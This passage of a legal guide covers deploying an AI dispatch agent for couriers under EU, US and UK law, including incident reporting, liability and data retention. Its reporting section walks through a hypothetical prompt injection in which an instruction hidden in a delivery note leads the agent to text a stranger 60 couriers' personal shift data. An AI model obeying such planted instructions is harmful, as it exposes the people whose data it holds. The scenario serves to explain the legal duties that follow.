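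The best evidence on the benefits of consultation comes from an OECD paper, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025). Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design and agreed on a version that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

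The result supports early consultation, but less firmly than Aloisi and De Stefano suggest when they write that consultation preserved the gains. The participants judged a simulation, and nobody measured the effects over a year of real production. Milanez calls for tests with more participants, sectors and countries. The result may also depend on the setting in Germany, where works councils can refuse their agreement and managers know it. A French council that can only give an opinion, or a courier who fills in a questionnaire, has less influence on the design.

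Bargaining is already possible without a new law. The Platform Work Directive lets member states allow unions and employers to agree on different arrangements for health and safety and consultation. Self-employed couriers can bargain too, because the Commission's 2022 competition-law guidelines allow collective agreements on their working conditions. For the delivery company, one agreement on speed limits, data and updates would probably cost less than separate disputes over each.

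### A timetable for the dispatch agent

Suppose the company starts on 4 January 2027 and employs all its staff in one country. The lengths of the German talks and the trial are estimates because no law fixes them.

| Step | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, vendor's documents, first meeting with representatives | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 1–4 |
| Draft of the combined file; couriers' views | Weeks 5–10 | Weeks 5–10 |
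| Consultation or negotiation, with an expert | Weeks 11–19 | Weeks 11–26 |
| Trial in one depot, with the discrimination test | Weeks 20–25 | Weeks 27–32 |
| Corrections, training, written information for everyone | Weeks 26–28 | Weeks 33–35 |
| Launch | 19 July 2027 | 6 September 2027 |

The company should either wait until after the consultation to sign the vendor's contract or include a right to withdraw in it. Otherwise it will have paid for a design that the representatives can no longer influence, and a judge may conclude that it made the decision before consulting them.

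A German conciliation board could add months to the schedule. So could the data-protection authority, which might take 14 weeks if the company found a high risk it couldn't reduce. If the company consulted the authority only at the end, the German launch would slip to 13 December, during the Christmas rush. The company should therefore finish a first draft of the data protection assessment by week 10 and, if a high risk remains, write to the authority then.

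## Reporting incidents and compensating people who are harmed

Even after a careful launch, the dispatch agent may leak data or hurt somebody. The vendor and the delivery company then have to notify the authorities, sometimes within a day, and pay for the damage. The laws differ on what counts as an incident and which losses must be compensated.

### A leaked rota, hour by hour

Suppose one depot still runs an older version of the agent, whose messaging tool accepts any phone number. At 18:10 on a Tuesday, a customer orders a parcel and hides an instruction in the delivery note. The agent follows the instruction and texts a stranger next week's rota, which lists the names, phone numbers and shift times of 60 couriers.

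At 20:45 a courier tells the depot manager that an unknown man has phoned her and knew when her shift ended. The manager switches off the messaging function and calls the vendor's emergency line. At 23:00 an engineer finds the note and the outgoing message in the log, and at 23:15 the vendor tells the delivery company.

Each firm's deadlines run from when it becomes aware of the incident. European data-protection authorities treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. The company can therefore argue that it became aware at 23:15. A strict authority might choose 20:45, so the company should plan to meet the deadline counted from 20:45.

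| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without undue delay | Vendor | Delivery company | GDPR |
| Without undue delay | Delivery company | The 60 couriers | GDPR, because the risk to them is high |
| In good time | Vendor | Customers using the faulty version | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Wednesday 23:00 | Vendor | National response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act, early warning |
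| Wednesday 23:15 | Delivery company | National response team or NIS2 authority | NIS2, early warning |
| Friday 23:00 | Vendor | National response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act, full notification |
| Friday 23:15 | Delivery company | Data-protection authority | GDPR |
| Friday 23:15 | Delivery company | National response team or NIS2 authority | NIS2, full notification |
| 14 days after a fix is available | Vendor | National response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act, final report |
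| One month after the full notification | Delivery company | National response team or NIS2 authority | NIS2, final report |

The two firms may have to file seven notices with the authorities about one text message. The vendor files its three through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the notice goes first to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes it on to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available, but may delay this in exceptional circumstances. A delay could be useful here, because other attackers who learned of the flaw could also use a delivery note to command an agent until the vendor fixed it.

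The vendor reports to authorities and separately informs its customers. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a guide by the security firm Compass, is therefore misleading when it describes the notice as a public report.

The company should warn the couriers the same night and change their shifts, because a stranger knows where they will be and when. The notice to the data-protection authority is less urgent and can follow in stages. It must describe what happened, roughly how many people are affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. Most of those facts are in the vendor's logs, so the contract should require the vendor to supply them within hours.

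### Whether NIS2 applies

NIS2 covers postal and courier services with at least 50 employees, or with turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. With 300 employees, the delivery company would be an "important entity", the less strictly supervised of the directive's two classes. A firm that only delivers hot meals from restaurants could argue that it provides no postal service, and whether that argument succeeds may depend on national law.

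Under NIS2, the company has to report only significant incidents, meaning those that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company or considerable damage to other people. An incident that lets a stranger follow the movements of sixty people probably meets the second test. If in doubt, the company should report, since doing so does not in itself increase its liability under NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act has the same rule. The GDPR doesn't, but German law lets authorities use a breach notice in proceedings to fine the company only if the company consents.

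The vendor might also have to report the incident under NIS2, because the directive's definition of a cloud service can cover software that customers use over the internet.

### The AI Act's further deadline

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider normally has up to 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The delivery company, as deployer, must inform the vendor immediately and then the authority.

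It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply, as with the right to an explanation in Article 86, but the vendor can reasonably plan for 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules for employment start. The company that built the language model may already have a separate duty, because makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report incidents to the AI Office, according to Mishcon de Reya.

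Once Article 73 applies, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, however, the vendor should close the security hole as quickly as possible. It can do both by switching off the messaging tool, saving a copy of the agent's state, telling the authority about the planned fix and then releasing it. The vendor should write these steps into its emergency plan in this order, because an engineer working under pressure may otherwise patch first and overwrite the evidence.

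### One event, four definitions

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the vendor must report a vulnerability only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it. It must also report severe incidents, meaning those that threaten the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could introduce malicious code. A personal data breach under the GDPR is a security breach that causes data to be lost, altered or disclosed. Under the AI Act, reporting depends on the result, such as serious harm to health or an infringement of rules that protect fundamental rights.

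| Event | Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR | NIS2 | AI Act, once it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent leak the rota | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, on a literal reading |
| A researcher demonstrates the same trick with invented data | No | No | No | No |
| The agent confuses two numbers and sends the rota to a customer | Possibly, as a severe incident | Yes, unless harm is unlikely | Probably not | Unclear |
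| A server fault stops all deliveries for a day | Only if it affects the product's security | Only if the missing data put people at risk | Yes | No |
| The agent gives women fewer deliveries for months | No | No | No | Yes |
| A courier breaks a leg trying to meet an impossible arrival time | No | No | No | Yes, if the harm is serious |

The last two rows are the most troubling. Until December 2027, a vendor that discovers its agent has discriminated for months does not have to report it to any authority. Labour law fills part of the gap for the broken leg. Under the 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers must record accidents that keep a worker off work for more than three working days and report accidents to the authorities as national law provides. But the directive protects workers, so an accident to one of the 200 self-employed couriers may not appear in any official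 record.

Read literally, the AI Act also covers a very broad range of incidents. If every GDPR infringement by a high-risk system were a serious incident, a late reply to a courier's request for her data might qualify. Authorities will need to set a threshold, and until they do, the vendor should report anything that affects many people or causes someone to lose their livelihood.

### Three months of reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

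Before September, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary schemes (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). They had little time to rehearse for the new reporting duty. On 3 September, eight days before the duty started, Brombach wrote that the CRA Single Reporting Platform was not yet available. Eleven days later, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that it was live.

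Public figures on the notices received since then are hard to find, so it is too early to judge whether vendors report on time or authorities can cope. The procedure can catch vendors out because, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, a manufacturer creates its account during its first submission and may report by email only if ENISA has officially declared the platform offline. A vendor should decide in advance who files, which country's team is responsible and what the early warning will contain. Vendors with fewer than 50 employees can be fined for missing the 72-hour deadline but not the 24-hour one.

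### The proposed single entry point

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposes a single EU-wide portal for reporting incidents, run by ENISA. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the portal would cover the GDPR, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the rules on banks' digital resilience, critical entities and electronic identification. The AI Act is not on that list, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry, asks for it to be added.

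The portal would change how companies report incidents but leave most deadlines unchanged. The one notable exception is the GDPR deadline, which would move from 72 to 96 hours, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The firm adds that Parliament expects the portal to open 18 months after the package enters into force, or up to two years if necessary.

Governments have resisted an EU-level portal. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, argues that such a portal would only complicate how countries already handle incidents. In June, Pisonero reported for Agence Europe, more than a dozen states supported a compromise in which ENISA would run an information point and each country could set up its own portal, provided the portals could exchange data. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's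 *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council prefers national entry points, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations can start only when Parliament has its own position.

If the Council prevails, the delivery company could send its GDPR and NIS2 notices through one national portal. That would save some data entry, but the company would still have to decide which definitions the leak meets, which is harder. A vendor established in another country might have to use a different entry point.

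Another change, proposed in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would save more work. Companies would have to notify the data-protection authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling the people affected. The company would still have to report the stolen rota. If the agent sent one courier's shift times to a trusted subcontractor by mistake, the company would only have to document the error internally. The drawback is that authorities would no longer be told about small leaks, which can be the first sign that an agent handles data badly.

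### Software as a product

Anyone the agent has injured may claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that never made clear whether software counted as a product.

The new definition of a product includes software, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive therefore covers an agent that people use only in a browser, which normally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Its reach is much wider than the smart devices and connected products that Mishcon de Reya associate with it. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

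The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older versions of the dispatch agent stay under the 1985 directive, at least until they are substantially modified. A customer who buys this month should ask for the delivery date in writing.

Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release and the cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A vendor also remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce or that a missing security update leaves unfixed.

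Proving a defect in an AI system is hard for a courier without a laboratory, so the directive helps in two ways. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect if:

- the vendor fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage
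- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions.

The notices from the Tuesday night may come up again in a compensation claim. The rule that notifying does not increase liability protects the act of filing, but it does not clearly make the contents secret, so a claimant could ask for the vendor's description of the flaw.

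### The injured courier

Suppose the agent bases its plans on the fastest riders' speeds, a danger already listed in the risk register. A courier who has fallen behind rides through a red light and breaks a leg. He earns €500 a week and cannot work for eight weeks, so he loses €4,000.

He can sue the vendor under the new directive whether he is employed or self-employed. He would argue that people are entitled to expect a dispatch system that does not push couriers to ride dangerously, and that the vendor could foresee the pressure. The vendor has two main replies. The first is that an arrival time is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. That looks weak, because the courier is complaining about the software that sets the times and records when he misses them. The second is that he ran a red light. A court may reduce his compensation because he was partly at fault,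 or refuse it if his fault was serious enough.

Postponing the AI Act makes his case harder. From December 2027, he could point to missing risk management as a breach of mandatory requirements and ask the court to presume a defect. Before then, he has to show in some other way that the design was unsafe or rely on the rule for technically complex cases.

He can recover his €4,000 in lost earnings because they result from a physical injury. He can claim for his bicycle only if he also uses it privately, since the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. He has three years to bring a claim from the day he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the party responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The delivery company should copy the relevant log entries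 into a case file as soon as it hears of the accident, because the action log keeps them for only six months.

If the courier is employed, accident insurance will usually pay first, regardless of fault. In Germany he can sue his employer only in narrow cases, such as when the employer caused the harm intentionally. In France he can claim more if the employer's fault was "inexcusable", for instance because it knew of the danger and did nothing. The insurer may recover its costs from the vendor. A self-employed courier may have no such insurance, which makes the claim against the vendor much more important to him.

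Like the vendor, the delivery company would count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent without the vendor's involvement, for example by replacing its speed model, and put the result into service.

### The suspended courier

Another courier loses her account because the agent mixed up her records with a colleague's. The manager approved the suspension nine seconds after opening it. The company corrects the mistake after two weeks, during which she would have earned €900.

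She gets nothing under the Product Liability Directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. If the suspension caused a medically recognised depression, she could claim for that illness and the resulting loss of earnings. The 60 couriers likewise have no product-liability claim for the leak of the rota itself. If the caller later attacked one of them, that courier could claim for the injury, and the attacker's part in it would not reduce the vendor's liability.

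| Claim | Courier with a broken leg | Courier wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability, against the vendor | Yes | No |
| GDPR, usually against the delivery company | Hard, unless unlawful data use caused the accident | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive, against the delivery company | If it broke a right that covers the courier | Yes |
| Accident insurance | Usually, if employed | No |
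| Contract or wages | Sick pay, if employed | Often |
| Equality law | If the times put a protected group at a disadvantage | If the reason was discriminatory |

#### Claims under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and non-material damage that results from an infringement. In the suspended courier's case, the manager's nine-second approval suggests a solely automated decision in breach of Article 22, and mixing up the records breaches the duty to keep data accurate. Her €900 loss results directly from both.

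The EU's Court of Justice has worked out most of the conditions for compensation under the GDPR since 2023. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), it held that a person must have suffered damage from the infringement, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. In a case on a hacked Bulgarian tax agency (C-340/21), it held that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can be damage, and that the controller has to prove its security measures were appropriate. In *juris* (C-741/21), it held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by blaming somebody who acted under its authority, such as a depot manager.

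The vendor is liable to her only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or ignored the company's instructions. If both firms are responsible, each owes her the full amount, and they divide it between themselves afterwards.

Compensation is often small. In a 2024 case against Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control over data alone. At that rate, the 60 couriers would receive a total of €6,000. That would do little to deter a vendor, but it is more than it would have cost to limit the messaging tool to known numbers. A courier whom the stranger had phoned could claim more.

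Claimants often rely on access requests to find out what happened. The Council's June draft would let companies refuse a request if the person made it to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. This should not affect a courier who wants to know why she lost her account, though companies may be tempted to treat any request that mentions compensation as abuse.

#### Claims under labour and equality law

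The Platform Work Directive entitles a courier to redress, including adequate compensation, if the company infringed her rights. This may be her simplest claim, because the directive requires a person to take every decision to suspend an account, and she can argue that nobody really took this one. The claim depends on whether her country has implemented the directive.

If she is an employee, she may not need to claim compensation, because an employer that wrongly refuses an employee's work generally still owes the wages, as in Germany. A self-employed courier has to rely on her contract, which may not promise a minimum amount of work. She can still ask a court to rule that she was an employee all along, which would entitle her to back pay and holiday.

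Equality law applies if the agent suspended her because of a protected characteristic, for example by penalising absences linked to a disability. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a worker does not have to prove that the employer was at fault. In 2023 the Court also applied the ban on discrimination to a self-employed contractor, a Polish television editor whose contract a public broadcaster did not renew after he published a video supporting same-sex couples (C-356/21). Deadlines can be very short. In Germany an employee normally has two months to demand compensation in writing, which may pass before anyone has analysed the agent's statistics. Unions can sometimes sue as well. The Bologna court that ruled against Deliveroo's ranking software ordered the company to pay €50,000 to the unions that brought the case.

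### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who have to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's breach of its duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it withdrew it that October.

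The suspended courier loses less from the directive's withdrawal than it may seem. Under the GDPR, the delivery company has to show that it handled her data lawfully, and in equality cases the burden of proof can also shift to the employer. The directive would have helped with proof where national law already allowed a claim, but it would not have created a new right to compensation. German tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, whereas French law can, and the directive would not have changed that.

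The gap is wider for people who deal with the agent but do not work under it. Suppose a florist loses €3,000 because the agent sends all the delivery company's couriers to another district. She was not injured, the error did not involve her personal data, and she is not the company's employee. She can sue the delivery company if her contract promised delivery and did not limit the company's liability. She has no contract with the agent's vendor, so to win a claim against it she would have to prove that the design was careless, without any special right to see the logs. In Germany she would probably lose even if she proved this.

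## Using the same agent in the United States and the United Kingdom

Suppose the delivery company opens depots in Los Angeles, Chicago, Denver, New York and London and wants to use the dispatch agent in all of them. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has an equivalent of the AI Act or the Platform Work Directive. American rules on AI at work come mostly from state and city law on discrimination and privacy, and British ones from data-protection and employment law.

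| Place | Rule | Status in December 2026 | Change to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Civil-rights rules on automated decisions | In force since 1 October 2025 | Four-year store for decision data |
| California | Privacy rules on automated decisions | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Notice before use; opt-out or appeal for some decisions |
| Illinois | Amended Human Rights Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Notice; no home ZIP codes |
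| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation, human review, three-year records |
| New York City | Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | None, unless the agent ranks people for hiring or promotion |
| United Kingdom | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | A person handles cases involving health data |

### California

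California's Civil Rights Council extended its anti-discrimination rules to automated decision systems last year. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI* (2025) quotes the definition of these systems, which includes software that "facilitates human decision making". A manager's careful review of each suspension therefore doesn't take the agent outside these rules, although it can take the agent outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

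The Council also doubled the time employers must keep records, from two years to four. The records include the data a system uses, the results it produces, and any data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. A Los Angeles depot with 100 workers and ten assignments each a day would accumulate about 1.5 million assignment records over four years.

Lawyers disagree about whether California's rules require bias testing. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues list it as a requirement in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*. The wording that Data Protection Report quotes only makes testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with the quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results. That wording better supports the view that testing is optional, but an employer that had done none would have a weaker defence.

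Separate rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which protects workers as well as customers, cover larger companies whose software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as pay, work assignments or suspension. The company must give notice before use, explain the system on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Letting couriers opt out of automated dispatching would be expensive, since somebody would have to dispatch them by hand. The company need not offer an opt-out for work assignments if the tool works for its stated purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. For other automated decisions, it can instead let people appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

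The shift planner needs the biggest change. Proposition 22, a 2020 California ballot measure, guarantees app-based couriers independent-contractor status only if the company does not dictate their dates, hours or minimum time online, or require them to accept particular deliveries to keep their access to the app. The dispatch agent assigns shifts, so for self-employed couriers in California it would have to offer slots they are free to decline, and it could not count refusals towards a suspension.

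### Illinois, Colorado and New York City

Illinois bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on hiring, discipline, dismissal or working conditions, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. A dispatch agent needs the parcel's ZIP code but not the courier's home ZIP code, so the vendor has to keep the two separate. In a city as segregated as Chicago, giving early shifts to couriers who live near the depot could sort them by race.

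Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The law imposes duties after an adverse outcome, which can include materially less favourable compensation, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A suspension would count as an adverse outcome, and a long run of evenings without offers might. The company already gives its European couriers a written explanation and a second review, which should cover most of Colorado's requirements.

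The January start date is uncertain because, according to Skadden, it depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules. The AI company xAI has also sued over the law, and LawFuel reports that a court has stayed enforcement until 14 days after it rules on a motion that xAI will file once the rules are final. The company should have its notices ready for January but need not expect fines that month.

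New York City requires an independent bias audit for tools that substantially help decide who is hired or promoted. The dispatch agent does neither, but the requirement would apply if it ranked couriers for a supervisor's job. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city inspectors had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

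The federal government is trying to get rid of state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and Skadden thinks Colorado's rewrite was probably a response to federal pressure. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. Relying on the federal government to remove these laws would be especially unwise for this product. California's employment rules and the Illinois amendment apply ordinary discrimination law to software, and such rules are probably harder to challenge than a statute written only for AI.

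### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

The vendor of the dispatch agent has no duties to couriers under employment law in the EU, but in the United States, couriers might be able to sue the vendor for discrimination. The leading US case concerns hiring software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's applicant-screening software and got none of them. The rejections often came within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In 2023 Mobley sued Workday but not the employers.

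In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Workday argued that it was a software vendor, not an employer. In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. Federal anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if its customers delegate to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. At the hearing, she had asked about a hypothetical tool that its vendor secretly designed to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know about the design would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agent liability nobody would be. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

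The judge distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision. The distance-only agent from the second section looks like the first kind. The full dispatch agent weighs punctuality and proposes suspensions, so its vendor could well be the employer's agent in the legal sense. The protection is narrower than in Europe in one respect, because these federal laws generally cover employees and applicants but not independent contractors.

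In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, a year later, the court also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software used signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, as a proxy for disability. The dispatch agent could make the same mistake if hospital appointments lowered a courier's reliability score.

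On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the collective and refuse a wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. The argument about scoring is stronger and could decide whether the collective survives. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

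Because of the dispute, a vendor should now record which customer switched on which function, and when, so that it can show whom its agent assessed.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that let an organisation use software alone to make significant decisions without first proving that they are necessary for a contract. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These duties apply unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and anyone assessing that must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

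For the 5,000 daily assignments, this removes the argument over whether dispatchers could do the work instead. Data-protection law would also allow the agent to suspend a courier by itself, with a human review afterwards. The company should still keep its current design for suspensions, because changing it would save only about three hours of managers' time a week. British tribunals also expect an investigation and a meeting before an employee is dismissed.

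The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. A significant automated decision that rests even partly on health information normally needs explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest. If a courier writes that she has broken her wrist and the agent cancels her shifts for the month, the cancellation probably violates this rule. The London version should pass such messages to a person.

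In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data-protection regulator, warned about purposes defined too broadly, access to more data than a task needs, and agents that infer sensitive facts nobody asked for. These warnings don't call for a different product, because the separate credentials and divided memory described earlier address the same risks.

### Four years or six months

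California's four-year retention duty is the hardest rule to fit into a common design. The design in the logging section deletes the action log after six months to respect European storage limits, which British law shares. Deleting it that early breaks the law in California, so no single retention period satisfies both sets of rules.

Firms usually don't have to choose between the rules, because the rules protect different people. A courier in Los Angeles who works for a Californian subsidiary falls under California's rules, and a courier in Lyon falls under the GDPR. The rules conflict when a firm runs its operations across the border, in either direction.

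If the company's head office in Lyon decides how the agent treats couriers in Los Angeles, the GDPR and Californian law both apply to the same records, because the GDPR covers data handled in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the people are. A Californian duty does not count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, because only EU or member-state law can create one. The company would have to rely instead on its legitimate interest in obeying the law where it operates. That should succeed, since the records also protect the couriers, but only if the company strictly limits access to them.

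A vendor in San Francisco with customers in France has the harder problem. Judge Lin's order of June 2026 let applicants from outside California use the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the vendor is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. If the record-keeping duty applied the same way, the vendor would have to keep a Lyon courier's log for four years even if its French customer told it to delete the log after six months. No court has gone that far, and the order concerned discrimination claims at an early stage. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge had called Workday's position "odd" because it would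 expose the company to the laws of every state and country.

Four Uber drivers, three working in Britain and one in Portugal, challenged their deactivation in an Amsterdam court. They could sue there because Uber's Dutch company controlled their data.

### Separate stores by place of work

The vendor can still avoid most of the conflict by sorting records according to where each person works:

1. The employer enters a place of work for every courier, and the software writes that person's records only to the store for that region.
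2. Each store has its own encryption keys, administrators and deletion schedule. No search runs across two stores.
3. A courier who moves from London to Los Angeles gets a new code. The old records stay in the European store and expire there.
4. Only totals leave a region.
5. A European company operates the European store and has the final say on deletion, even if the vendor's parent is Californian.

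The fifth point addresses the June order as far as a design can, by moving the conduct as well as the data out of California.

| Record | EU and UK store | US store |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Six months | Four years |
| Text of messages the agent used for a decision | One month | Four years |
| Lateness flags that managers can see | Two months | Two months, then archive only |
| Data used to customise the agent | Deleted when no longer needed | Four years |

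California's duty in the second row is easy to miss because it probably covers the message itself, not just the category that the European log stores. California's privacy law also limits how long companies keep data, so the archive should hold only what the four-year rule requires, and neither managers nor the agent should be able to search it.

Sharing test data between regions can undo the separation. If the vendor uses test cases from Lyon to tune the agent for the Los Angeles depot, those cases arguably become Californian records that must be kept for four years. Each region therefore needs its own test cases, or invented ones.

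### One strict design or several versions

A vendor could build one version that meets the strictest rule in any of its markets, or maintain a version for each market. Suppose it replaces the language model four times a year, and testing a version after each replacement takes 15 working days. Testing one version would take 60 working days a year. Testing six, for the EU, the UK and the four American locations, would take 360, which is more than one full-time engineer works in a year.

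The strict design moves some of that cost to the customer. European-style oversight takes about 30 hours a week for 500 people, which would cost an American depot group of that size about $55,000 a year at $35 an hour. Much of this oversight is also useful in the United States. If a manager really decides on suspensions, California's privacy rules on automated decisions do not apply to them, and the manager provides the human review that Colorado calls for. One strict rule on who decides is therefore cheaper than several lenient ones.

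It fails where the rules conflict. Retention is the clearest example. The Californian shift planner is another, since a rota with European protections would cause the company's contractors to lose their legal status as contractors. Bias testing also differs, because large American employers already report their workforce by race and sex to the federal government and can use the data they hold to test for racial bias. In the EU, the company would first need to collect that data through the voluntary questionnaire.

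Keeping one risk file for all markets could give American claimants access to an employer's bias-testing results. In May 2026 another judge in the Workday case refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. But showing a document to outsiders generally ends the privilege, and a European platform has to give its data protection assessment to workers' representatives. It is better to run routine tests on the assumption that everyone will read them, because in California an employer can hardly use good results in its defence while keeping them secret. Lawyers' advice on a particular American dispute is better kept in a separate file.

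The vendor should therefore sell one program, with the same limits everywhere on what the agent may decide, and make storage, shifts, notices and bias tests regional settings. It should lock those settings to the place of work, so that a manager in Lyon can't choose the California settings to keep a longer record of somebody's lateness.
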